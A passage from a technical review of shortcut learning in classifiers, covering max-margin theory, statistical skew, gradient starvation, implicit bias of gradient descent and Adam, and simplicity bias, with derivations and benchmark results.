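Their data model has no hard or easy examples. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The input has d coordinates:

x = [B·z, y, δ]

The last part, δ, consists of d − 2 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, unrelated to the label. Without them, this would be the four-point dataset, and the max-margin classifier would not use the shortcut.

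The noise matters because a classifier can use it to tell individual examples apart. It can raise the margins of the k minority examples by setting its weights on the noise to a multiple of the sum of their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The squared length of a noise vector is about d, so each minority example's own vector raises its margin in proportion to d. The effect on a majority example's margin is a sum of random terms that largely cancel, so its typical size is proportional to only √(kd).

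For example, with k = 100 and d = 40,000, noise weights that add 2 to every minority margin have a squared length of roughly 4k/d, or 0.01, and change a majority margin by only about 0.1 in either direction. A shortcut weight slightly above 1/B can then give the majority examples a margin of 1, and the 2 units from the noise do the same for the minority. The total squared length is about 4k/d + 1/B², while the stable feature alone needs a squared length of 1. This is the construction from the previous theorem, with noise now providing the correction of small squared length for the minority group.

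This doesn't yet settle the matter, because a classifier that relies on the stable feature can use the noise as well. Puli and colleagues' first theorem compares all the options. Let w_z and w_y be the max-margin weights on the shortcut and stable coordinates, and n the number of training examples. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, if

- n > N₀ and 0 < k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n), and
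- B > C₂ √(d/k),

then B·w_z > w_y with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n).

The proof divides the separating weight vectors into those with B·w_z > w_y and those with B·w_z ≤ w_y. For the second group, it averages the margin conditions over the k minority examples and nine times as many majority examples, which is why k must be below n/10. The average shows that the squared length of these vectors is at least about 1/(4 + d/(10k)), which is close to 10k/d when d is much larger than k. The vector built from the shortcut and noise has a squared length of only about 4k/d + 1/B². The condition on B keeps 1/B² small enough to preserve the gap between the two squared lengths, and the condition on d limits the random changes to the majority margins.

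On a new minority example, the margin is w_y − B·w_z plus a noise term that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If B·w_z exceeds w_y, the classifier is wrong more often than right on such examples. Minority training examples still get margins of at least 1 because the classifier has memorized their noise.

### Fewer weights than examples

A corollary by Puli and colleagues shows that a linear model can favour the shortcut without overparameterization (having more weights than training examples), which researchers often blame for memorization. Let d = τn, with τ between 0 and 1, so that there are fewer weights than examples. The conclusion B·w_z > w_y still holds if B is large enough and k is smaller than both n/10 and τn/(C₁ log(3n)). The classifier needs enough noise dimensions to memorize the minority group, which can be much smaller than the training set.

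However, the guarantee covers only extreme cases. The constants chosen in the proof make C₁ larger than five million. If there are fewer weights than examples, the training set must therefore contain more than 100 million examples before the corollary allows even one minority example.

Puli and colleagues ran another experiment at a more ordinary scale, with d = 300, B = 10 and 1,000 training examples. The shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. The linear model reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss of around 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%. After 50,000 epochs, test accuracy remained no better than chance. The model classified about 90% of new majority examples correctly, compared with about 30% of new minority examples.

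Contrary to their explanation, the max-margin solution cannot cause this failure. The weight vector u with u_y = 1 and every other weight at 0 uses only the stable feature and gives every training example a margin of 1. The max-margin vector w is the shortest vector whose margins are all at least 1. Moving w slightly towards u keeps all margins at 1 or more, so it cannot make w shorter. Therefore w_y ≥ ‖w‖², and the squared length of the noise weights is at most w_y − w_y², which is never more than 1/4.

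The training set had about 100 minority examples, and the average of their label-multiplied noise vectors has length about √3. Noise weights of length 1/2 or less can therefore add at most about 0.87 to the average minority margin. Since that average must be at least 1, w_y − B·w_z must be at least 0.13. At this scale, the exact max-margin classifier relies more on the stable feature than on the shortcut, and it classifies most new minority examples correctly.

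The trained model did the opposite, so its weights were still far from the max-margin direction. Training may not have fully converged. The optimizer may also be responsible, because Puli and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the regularized version of this experiment, and Adam can favor a different margin from the one in the theorem. The run is good evidence that a linear model can fit its training data perfectly using a shortcut and noise, but not that maximizing the margin makes it do so.

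The same calculation shows that, in this data model, the shortcut can outweigh the stable feature in the exact solution only if there are at least about four noise dimensions per minority example, and the experiment had three. The proof requires millions, so the true threshold could be anywhere from about four to millions.

The regularized version had 800 dimensions, or about eight per minority example, so the calculation doesn't rule out a max-margin explanation there. With a penalty coefficient of 10⁻⁸, test accuracy rose only to about 50%. Weaker penalties made little difference, and stronger ones gave worse accuracy than no penalty. Puli and colleagues reason that, when the norm of the weights must stay small, the factor B lets the model lower the loss more by using the shortcut than by using the stable feature. In the NeurIPS abstract, they conclude only that a preference for large margins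 "may be unsuitable" for such tasks, and propose uniform margins instead.

### When the stable feature is noisy

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had already used a memorization argument in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), but with a different assumption about the stable feature. In their linear model, the stable feature and the shortcut are both noisy measurements, but the shortcut is far more precise. If the noise in the stable feature has a standard deviation of 1, the feature points to the wrong class on about 16% of examples. A classifier that uses only the stable feature has to memorize a fixed share of the whole training set, while one that uses only the shortcut has to memorize just the minority group.

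Memorizing an example requires putting weight on its noise features, so the squared length of the first classifier grows with n, while that of the second grows with the number of minority examples. When that number is small enough, the second classifier is shorter, so the max-margin classifier relies on the shortcut. The theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority groups, that there are at least 100 such examples, and that the noise features are not too large. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without any noise features, a classifier cannot memorize examples, and training that gives each group equal total weight brings the worst-group error below one quarter in a large-sample limit.

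Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds. They passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network, projected its output onto varying numbers of random features and fitted a linear classifier with the groups weighted equally. With 90 random features, the worst-group error was 17.7% in training and 26.6% in testing. Models large enough to reach zero training error had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%.

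Equal weighting fails in the large models for the same reason that correlation didn't matter in the four-point dataset. Once the data are separable, reweighting an example doesn't change the requirement that its margin be at least 1, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Removing majority examples also removes their margin requirements, which can include those of the hard examples that made the shortcut worthwhile. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with more than 60% for large networks trained on all the data with equal group weights and 25.6% for the best small network trained the same way.

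Puli and colleagues object that in this theory the shortcut contains information that the stable feature lacks, so even the best predictor for the training distribution would use it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss on data from the training distribution. Such results do not apply when the stable feature predicts the label perfectly. But the wrong labels in Waterbirds and CelebA make a noisy stable feature a more realistic assumption than the objection suggests.

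The theories also differ on whether overparameterization is required. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem requires many more noise features than training examples, but the corollary by Puli and colleagues does not. The two are compatible because in both cases the classifier must be able to memorize the minority group with only a small increase in weight norm. A model with fewer weights than training examples may still have several weights for every minority example.

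### When there is no noise to memorize

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) analyzed a version of the four-point dataset in which both features are 0 or 1. Every classifier whose stable weight is larger than the absolute value of its shortcut weight has zero training error, but gradient descent slowly converges to the one that ignores the shortcut.

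Puli and colleagues summarize this work as concluding that standard training learns only the stable feature, and they attribute that conclusion to the absence of noise dimensions. Ahuja and colleagues made a narrower claim, that a max-margin classifier solves the problem "only in this example". On the larger benchmark task that the example simplifies, with data from three training environments, they found that standard training had an error rate of 42%, while a model trained on data with shuffled shortcut values made almost no errors.

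## How finite training leaves shortcut weight behind

In the four-point dataset, a classifier trained for any realistic length of time keeps some weight on the shortcut, although the max-margin direction has none. Unlike geometric skew, which depends only on which distinct examples are in the training set, this statistical skew depends on how many examples each group has.

The shortcut gains its weight early in training. When all weights are zero, every example has a margin of zero and contributes equally to the gradient, so the first step follows the average of label times input. If a share p of the examples are majority examples (1, B) and the rest are minority examples (1, −B), that average is (1, (2p − 1)B). For B = 1 and p = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, it is (1, 0.9), which is 42 degrees away from the max-margin direction (1, 0). By the time training favours the stable feature, the gradients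 have become small.

### An exact solution

Let a be the weight on the stable feature and b the weight on the shortcut, with B = 1. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss,

da/dt = p exp(−(a + b)) + (1 − p) exp(−(a − b))

db/dt = p exp(−(a + b)) − (1 − p) exp(−(a − b))

The majority margin is a + b and the minority margin is a − b. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives each margin an equation of its own, with the same form as in the one-example model:

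d(a + b)/dt = 2p exp(−(a + b)) and d(a − b)/dt = 2(1 − p) exp(−(a − b))

Starting from zero, the solutions are

a + b = log(1 + 2pt) and a − b = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The stable weight is half the sum and grows like log t. The shortcut weight, half the difference, converges to ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 for p = 0.95.

| Time t | Stable weight | Shortcut weight | Ratio | Confidence, majority | Confidence, minority |
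|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 | 0.99995 | 0.999 |
| 100,000,000 | 17.59 | 1.47 | 0.08 | 0.999999995 | 0.9999999 |

The second equation also explains the limit. It can be written as

db/dt = exp(−a) × [p exp(−b) − (1 − p) exp(b)]

The bracket doesn't contain a, so it reaches zero at the same b as in a model with no stable feature. At that b, the two groups' contributions to the shortcut weight's gradient cancel. The stable weight only slows the approach to this value, through the factor exp(−a). Later gradients therefore never remove the shortcut weight here, and only make it small relative to the growing stable weight. Reducing the ratio of the shortcut weight to the stable weight to 0.01 would take a time of about 10⁶⁴. With the logistic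 loss the limit is the same, although the shortcut weight first overshoots it slightly, reaching about 1.52 at t = 100.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear model with the logistic loss on 2,048 examples from this distribution. The shortcut's share of the weight vector seemed to stall, at a higher level when the correlation was stronger. Time in gradient flow corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps, so at their learning rate of 0.001, reaching even t = 10,000 would take ten million steps.

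### A bounded contribution

In the formula w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t) from Soudry and colleagues, the shortcut weight here comes entirely from the bounded remainder ρ. Logits grow without limit along the shortcut only if the max-margin direction ŵ includes the shortcut. In the two-point example with the hidden bird, ŵ gives the shortcut a weight of 2/3, so the learned shortcut weight grows like ⅔ log t and exceeds 11 at t = 10⁸.

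The four-point classifier also labels every minority point correctly, because a − b is positive from the start, but its confidence is lower on these points. In the long run, the odds it gives to the wrong class are 19 times as high for a minority point as for a majority point, which matches the 95:5 split of the data.

The classifier makes errors only if its inputs change at test time. If the shortcut's value rises from 1 to C, the minority margin becomes a − Cb, which is negative once C exceeds a/b. That threshold is 5.7 at t = 10⁴ and about 12 at t = 10⁸. The classifier makes the same error on a photograph whose stable feature is fainter than in training by the same factor.

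The shortcut's strength, B, determines how early its contribution to the logit, Bb, approaches its limit. The limit is the same for every B, and the remaining distance shrinks roughly like exp(−B²a) as the stable weight a grows. With B = 10, the contribution is within 1% of its limit when a is 0.05. The classifier therefore misclassifies every minority point until a passes 1.47, at about t = 8. With B = 0.1, the contribution is only 0.16 even when a reaches 18.

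### The general theorem

Nagarajan and colleagues extend the result to any easy-to-learn task in which the stable features have the same distribution in both groups of the training set. This condition rules out geometric skew. Write w_s for the shortcut weight and F for the size of the stable features' contribution to the logit. For gradient flow from zero on the exponential loss, their second theorem states, informally, that at late times

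c₁ log[(1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / log t ≤ B w_s / F ≤ c₂ log[p / (1 − p)] / log t

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on t. Both bounds are zero when p is ½, and both increase with p. The known 1/log t rate of convergence holds whatever the dataset, so it could not explain why a stronger correlation makes the shortcut more persistent. This theorem does.

The upper bound follows from the bracket argument. For any stable features, B w_s stops growing at ½ log(p/(1 − p)), while F keeps growing like log t. The lower bound holds because the shortcut gains a certain amount of weight before the gradients fade. In the full version, that amount goes to zero for a very weak shortcut, as with B = 0.1.

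### Duplicating the majority

In real data, a small minority group usually creates both a statistical and a geometric skew. To separate the two, Nagarajan and colleagues built a control dataset in which every image appears twice, once with a shortcut that matches the label and once with one that contradicts it. They then made a second dataset by duplicating the matching images until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new margin conditions, so this dataset has a statistical skew but no geometric one.

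They trained a fully connected network on 30,000 handwritten digits, using an extra image channel with all its pixels on or off as the shortcut. In a ten-class version, they trained a ResNet on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with colored lines as the shortcut. In both cases, the network trained on skewed data lost more accuracy than the control when they changed the shortcut's strength and its relation to the label, but on CIFAR-10 even the control was not fully robust. They suspect another cause, specific to how neural networks learn. The experiment therefore shows that statistical skew contributes in networks, but not that it is the only remaining cause.

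A third test used a table of people's weight, height and habits, with obesity as the label and use of public transport as the shortcut. The majority and minority groups had the same number of distinct people, but duplicates raised the majority's share of the data to 75% or 85%. A linear classifier trained for 10,000 epochs, far longer than it needed to fit the data, slowly reduced the shortcut's share of its weights, and did so more slowly when the majority's share was 85%.

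### Two suggested remedies

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest oversampling the minority group until both groups count equally. In the four-point dataset this sets p to ½, so the shortcut never gains any weight. Geometric skew remains, because oversampling does not change the max-margin solution.

They also suggest weight decay, because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution exponentially. But the minimum of the penalized loss still puts weight on the shortcut. For the four points with p = 0.95 and a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) with λ = 0.0005, the minimum is at a = 5.16 and b = 1.23. The ratio b/a is 0.24, about what training without a penalty reaches by t = 1,000. A weaker penalty lowers the ratio, but training then takes longer to reach the minimum.

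### When a fitted example stops teaching

In statistical skew, shrinking gradients let a feature keep the weight it gained early. They can also prevent another feature from gaining weight. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction q also contains a second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either is enough to identify the examples that contain it.

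A linear version with the exponential loss shows the mechanism. Let c be the weight on the common feature and r the weight on the rarer one:

dc/dt = q exp(−(c + r)) + (1 − q) exp(−c)

dr/dt = q exp(−(c + r))

The rarer feature learns only from examples that also contain the common one, so its gradient shrinks as c grows. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives

c = r + ((1 − q)/q) × (exp(r) − 1)

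For q = 0.1, the rarer feature's weight r is only 0.67 when the common feature's weight has reached 9.2. It doesn't reach 3 until the common feature's weight is about 175, at around t = 10⁷⁶. If the common feature were missing from the data, r would reach 3 at t = 191.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a similar limit for a small nonlinear network trained with cross-entropy, under strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights. When q = 0.1 and training stops once confidence reaches 99.99% on every example of the class, confidence on an input with only the rarer feature is at most 72%. They also brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs. A standard network trained on these images was 100% accurate on test images altered the same way, but only 43.2% accurate on the unaltered versions.

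The linear example is also a case of margin maximization, because the common feature alone gives every example a margin of 1 and the max-margin direction ignores the rarer feature. The rarer feature's weight grows like log log t, the rate that the theorem of Soudry and colleagues allows for ρ in exceptional cases. Unlike this common feature, a shortcut is wrong on some examples, and those examples continue to contribute to the gradient. Once a network has fitted the backgrounds on Waterbirds, most of its remaining gradient comes from the 240 exceptions, which it can memorize.

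### The theory of gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formalized the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. Their motivating example is a two-dimensional task with two classes that a straight line can almost separate. A small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a small margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not change this.

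The analysis covers two-class networks wide enough that their output stays approximately linear in the parameters during training (the neural tangent kernel regime). Let Φ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, with one row per example, multiplied by that example's label. Its singular value decomposition is Φ = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are the features, the diagonal entries s_j of S are their strengths, and the entries of U give how much of each feature each example contains. The network's response to feature j, z_j, is the sum of the examples' margins weighted by column j of U.

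The loss is cross-entropy plus (λ/2) times the squared length of the parameters. Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite its minimization as a problem with one variable α_i per example. At the solution, α_i is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, which is also the size of that example's gradient. These variables evolve as

dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) U S² Uᵀ α]

where η is the learning rate. The first term in the brackets is the margin that corresponds to α, and the second is the margin that the network would have if its parameters were built from α. The solution is the point where the two agree. The off-diagonal entries of U S² Uᵀ couple the examples: if two of them share a strong feature, fitting one raises the margin of the other and lowers its α.

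"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" says that feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the response to feature 2 at the solution. It proves that this happens for two features with s_1 > s_2 when U is close to the identity matrix, so that each example consists mostly of one feature with a small amount δ of the other. For instance, with δ = 0.3, λ = 0.01 and s_2² = 1, raising s_1² from 2 to 10 lowers the response to feature 2 from about 2.2 to 1.8. This is because the example that consists mostly of feature 2 now gets more of its margin from feature 1 and needs less from feature 2.

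The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and a drop like this one is far from leaving a feature unlearned. It also describes the solution but not how training reaches it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the proof does not show gradients diminishing over the iterations. The equation for α describes a search for the solution of the rewritten problem, not gradient descent on the network's weights.

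### Does it apply to shortcuts?

Puli and colleagues object that the assumption about U fails in their own linear task. For a linear model, Φ contains the inputs themselves, so a U close to the identity would make any two examples nearly orthogonal, with an inner product much smaller than 1. In their data, the shortcut is 10 or −10. When two examples have the same label and the same shortcut value, the shortcut contributes 100 to their inner product and the stable feature contributes 1. The noise term is positive for about half of these pairs, so their inner product exceeds 101.

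Inner products depend on the units of the data, but the objection also holds for cosines, which don't. The squared length of an input in the 300-dimensional version is about 400, so any two of the roughly 900 majority examples, once multiplied by their labels, typically have a cosine of about 0.25. The problem is general, because a shortcut is by definition something that most examples share, whereas a U close to the identity ties each feature mainly to one example. The theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues therefore can't explain why the linear model relied on the shortcut, or why spectral decoupling, the logit penalty they derived from their theory, removed that reliance. The objection doesn't rule out gradient starvation in a broader sense, since the gradient of a fitted example shrinks whatever U looks like.

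LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give better evidence that large majority margins hold back the stable feature in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyzed a two-layer network trained with the logistic loss on fresh random batches of data. The label depends on the stable feature, which is whether two input coordinates have the same sign. No linear function can compute this feature, but a third coordinate is a linear shortcut. The shortcut weight first grows exponentially fast. The majority group's large margins then slow learning, and the stable feature stays suppressed. Even with enough data to learn the task if the shortcut were absent, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and zero on the minority group.

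The proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the stable feature without forgetting the shortcut, using separate groups of neurons for each. This resembles the four-point dataset, where the shortcut keeps its weight while the stable feature's weight grows larger.

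The difference between the groups may appear very early. For a simplified data model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that the growth of majority margins always slows down, while the growth of minority margins either speeds up or slows down less than that of comparable majority examples. In the four-point dataset, growth slows for both groups, but at the start the slowdown is 361 times as strong for the majority margin.

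In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) saw the same order of learning on colored handwritten digits. The network learned the color first, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches reduced the network's reliance on color, and adding noise to the images increased it. Their theory, which uses squared error, also predicts that networks learn such shortcuts first, so this early preference is not limited to cross-entropy.

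## How far the linear theory carries over to deep networks and other optimizers

The networks that fail on Waterbirds are nonlinear. A ResNet-50, for example, has about 50 layers of weights, and maximizing its margin is a nonconvex problem that may have more than one solution. Part of the linear theory still holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.

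### Homogeneous networks

Let θ be the vector of all the weights in a network. The network is homogeneous of order M if multiplying θ by any s > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of s:

f(sθ; x) = s^M f(θ; x)

A linear classifier has order 1. The most common activation function, the ReLU, returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its input doubles its output. A stack of M fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLUs between them and no constant terms therefore has order M. For example, doubling every weight of such a three-layer network multiplies its logits by eight. Dividing the smallest margin by ‖θ‖^M gives the normalized margin, which allows comparison between networks of different scale.

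In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) proved that a smoothed version of the normalized margin rises once the training loss is below a threshold. For the exponential loss L averaged over n examples, the threshold is 1/n, and below it every training example has a positive margin. The smoothed version replaces the smallest margin with log(1/(nL)), which is at most log n lower.

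The proof for gradient flow splits the gradient into a part along θ, which changes only the scale, and a perpendicular part g, which changes only the direction. The logarithm of the smoothed normalized margin then grows at a rate of at least

‖g‖² / (L log(1/(nL)))

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the weights are still changing direction. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Position* that Lyu and Li also saw this growth in fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR.

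Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, added that the direction of θ converges. Its limit is a stationary point of the problem of finding the shortest θ that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The length of θ grows like (log t)^(1/M) and the output grows like the M-th power of that length, so the logits still grow like log t at any depth.

### Stationary points with a smaller margin

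A stationary point satisfies the KKT conditions. These guarantee the largest margin for a linear classifier, but *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* points out that they don't guarantee even a local optimum for a deeper network.

The network f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, trained on a single example (1, 2) with label +1, shows how this can happen. The weights u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = 0 give a margin of 1 with a squared length of 2. This point is stationary because the gradient on u₂ is proportional to v₂, the gradient on v₂ is proportional to u₂, and both weights are zero. Yet u₂ = v₂ = 0.71, with the other two weights at zero, gives the same margin with a squared length of 1.

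Gradient flow leaves the worse solution if u₂ and v₂ start slightly above zero, but this can take too long to happen in practice. If they start at 0.001 and the other pair starts at 1, u₂ and v₂ catch up only when all four weights reach 1,000. The margin is then three million, and because margins grow like log t, the time needed is exponential in that number.

The starting weights can therefore matter more in practice than the theoretical limit. The same survey describes this effect in deeper versions of the network, which keep a separate chain of weights for each input. In the limit, these networks favour predictors that use few inputs. But if the starting weights are large and training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰, they favour the ordinary max-margin predictor. Fully connected linear networks converge to that predictor at any depth.

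In nonlinear networks, the normalized margin measures how large an output the weights produce relative to their norm. Unlike in the linear case, it is not the smallest distance from a training example to the decision boundary, so the boundary can pass close to an example even when the normalized margin is large.

### Biases, residual connections and normalization

Most networks in use are not homogeneous. Constant terms (biases) after the first layer break homogeneity, and so do residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For example, v·ReLU(wx) + wx has a term of order 2 in the weights and a term of order 1. Multiplying the weights by 10 multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by 10, so the second matters less as the weights grow.

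Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, built a theory on this observation. They require the deviation from homogeneity to grow more slowly than the output can. Once the loss falls below a stricter threshold, which depends on the size of the deviation, the normalized margin rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges. If the network is also smooth enough, the limit is a stationary point of the margin problem for a simplified network that keeps only the highest-order terms. Their conditions for margin growth and convergence cover residual networks with 18 to 152 layers, but only without batch normalization.

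Normalization layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so scaling up the weights before them hardly changes their output. Cai and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover these layers or the softmax in a transformer's attention layers. This excludes standard transformers and the usual ResNet-50 with batch normalization. The linear theorem applies to the last layer of such a network if the earlier layers stay fixed, but in ordinary training they change too.

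### Adam and the learning-rate schedule

For linear classifiers, gradient descent favours the L2 margin (relative to the length of the weight vector), and Adam run on the whole dataset favours the L∞ margin (relative to the largest absolute weight). Adam rescales its steps so that weights with small gradients can move as fast as those with large ones, much as in sign gradient descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient.

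The choice of norm can reduce the influence of a shortcut that is larger in scale than the stable feature. For a single example with a stable feature of 1 and a shortcut of 10, the L2 solution has weights proportional to (1, 10), so the shortcut contributes 100 times as much to the logit as the stable feature. The L∞ solution has equal weights, so the shortcut contributes 10 times as much. But in the two-point example with the hidden bird, the weights (5/3, 2/3) are the solution under both norms, so switching to Adam would not remove the shortcut.

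Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, showed that for deeper networks Adam's preference depends on how quickly the learning rate falls. For a homogeneous network of order 3, their results are as follows:

| Learning rate at step t | Margin that Adam favours |
|---|---|
| falls faster than t^(−0.67) | L∞ |
| falls like a power between t^(−0.67) and t^(−0.17) | L∞, if the gradient's direction converges and no entry of the limit is zero |
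| falls more slowly than t^(−0.17), or stays constant | a weighted L2 margin that differs from run to run |

For order M, the two exponents are 1/M − 1 and 1/M − 1/2, so a constant learning rate belongs in the last row whenever M exceeds 2. The loss then falls so fast that Adam's running averages of squared gradients lag behind, because they can shrink by no more than a factor β₂ (usually 0.999) per step. Older gradients therefore continue to determine the relative sizes of these averages, and Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step multiplier for each weight. The multipliers depend on the history of the run, so different starting weights can lead to different final directions on the same data. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi proved that no single norm describes the result.

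Adam also makes the logits grow much faster than gradient descent does. Unless the learning rate falls very quickly, −log L rises by about half of −log β₂ per step. With β₂ = 0.999, the smallest margin gains about one unit every 2,000 steps, whereas under gradient descent it grows like log t. This holds only while gradients are large compared with Adam's constant ε, which the theory sets to zero.

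Gronich and Vardi tested the predictions on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 MNIST digits as even or odd. With ε = 0, the learning rate that decayed fastest gave the largest L∞ margin, and the constant and nearly constant rates gave the smallest. The order was the same with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, although some L∞ margins shrank late in training as ε began to dominate. They did not study shortcuts. In the last regime, weights with large past gradients get smaller steps, which might hold back a shortcut that produced large gradients early on.

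### Simplicity bias

A rival explanation is that networks rely on shortcuts because shortcuts are simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best accuracy possible from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "slab" feature, along which the two classes alternate, needs more.

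Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units. The first input, called linear, is 1 or −1, matching the label. The second, called the slab, is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other. Either input is enough to predict the label, and the remaining inputs are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent on the first layer, the weights on the linear input are close to ±2/√k, while those on the slab input remain negligible. They describe this as favoring simplicity over a larger margin.

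This is true of the distance to the boundary, which is 1 here but could be 1.12 with a bent boundary that also used the slab. The normalized margin gives the opposite result. Ignoring the noise, suppose the positive examples are (1, 1) and (1, −1). A hidden unit with weights (1, 0) responds to both, and its outputs sum to 2. A unit with weights of the same length that responds to only one example can output at most √2. The shortest weights that give every example a margin of 1 therefore have entries of exactly ±2/√k for the linear input and ignore the slab, so margin maximization predicts the same network as simplicity bias.

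If the linear input's values fall below about 0.58 in size, the network with the largest normalized margin does use the slab. Shah and colleagues state that their theorem still holds when the linear input separates the classes by much less than the slab does, which margin maximization would not predict. However, they used the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's margin reaches 1, so the theorem describes early learning and does not establish where long training with cross-entropy would end.

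Their experiments showed the same preference in larger networks. In one dataset, images had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and both halves always matched the label. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, used only the digit. Randomly swapping the bottom halves between images did not change their outputs, although one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

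In another experiment, the simple feature could classify only 95% of the examples correctly, while several slab features could classify all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature. They reached 98% to almost 100% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on new data, so they must have memorized most of the training examples that the simple feature misclassified.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that demonstrations of simplicity bias use semi-synthetic data because "feature" has no general definition. It gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

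Simplicity in this sense cannot explain why the linear models in Nagarajan et al. and Puli et al. relied on the shortcut, since a single straight boundary was enough for either feature.

### Gradient descent and Adam on the same data

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent and Adam on a two-layer ReLU network. In one setting, the negative class is a cluster around (−0.375, 0), and the positive class has two clusters, around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). Gradient descent learned the straight boundary x₁ = 0, which ignores the second coordinate, while Adam learned a bent boundary that uses both coordinates.

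This has been proved for simplified versions of the two optimizers, gradient descent and sign gradient descent. When a unit responds to both positive clusters, they pull its weights in nearly opposite directions along the second coordinate, so the pulls mostly cancel. Gradient descent then barely changes the weight on that coordinate, but sign gradient descent still takes a full-sized step because it uses only the gradient's sign.

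Vasudeva and colleagues call the straight boundary's margin suboptimal. The boundary passes 0.225 from the nearest cluster center, compared with 0.335 for the best boundary. But each optimizer found the solution that does better under its own norm, at least when the calculation uses only the cluster centers. For a fixed L2 length, a unit with weights (1, 0) has a total output of 0.45 on the two positive centers, while a unit pointing at one of them has only 0.375. If the limit is on the largest weight instead, a unit with weights (1, 1) has a total output of 0.525, compared with 0.45 for (1, 0).

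The proofs can't show that margin maximization was the cause, because they use a linear loss, which gives every example the same influence throughout training. The examples with the smallest margins therefore never dominate. With cross-entropy and 5,000 samples, the boundaries differed in the same way, but Adam was only 0.32 percentage points more accurate.

The differences were larger on some datasets with shortcuts:

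| Test | SGD accuracy (%) | Adam accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a colored patch, colors swapped | 66.6 | 86 |
| Digit-and-vehicle images, worst group | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Digit-and-vehicle images, worst group after retraining the last layer | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| CelebA, worst group | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 43.7 | 69.6 |

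SGD (stochastic gradient descent) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The digits matched the labels on 95% of the digit-and-vehicle training images. The last two rows are language tasks. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, it predicts whether a comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups.

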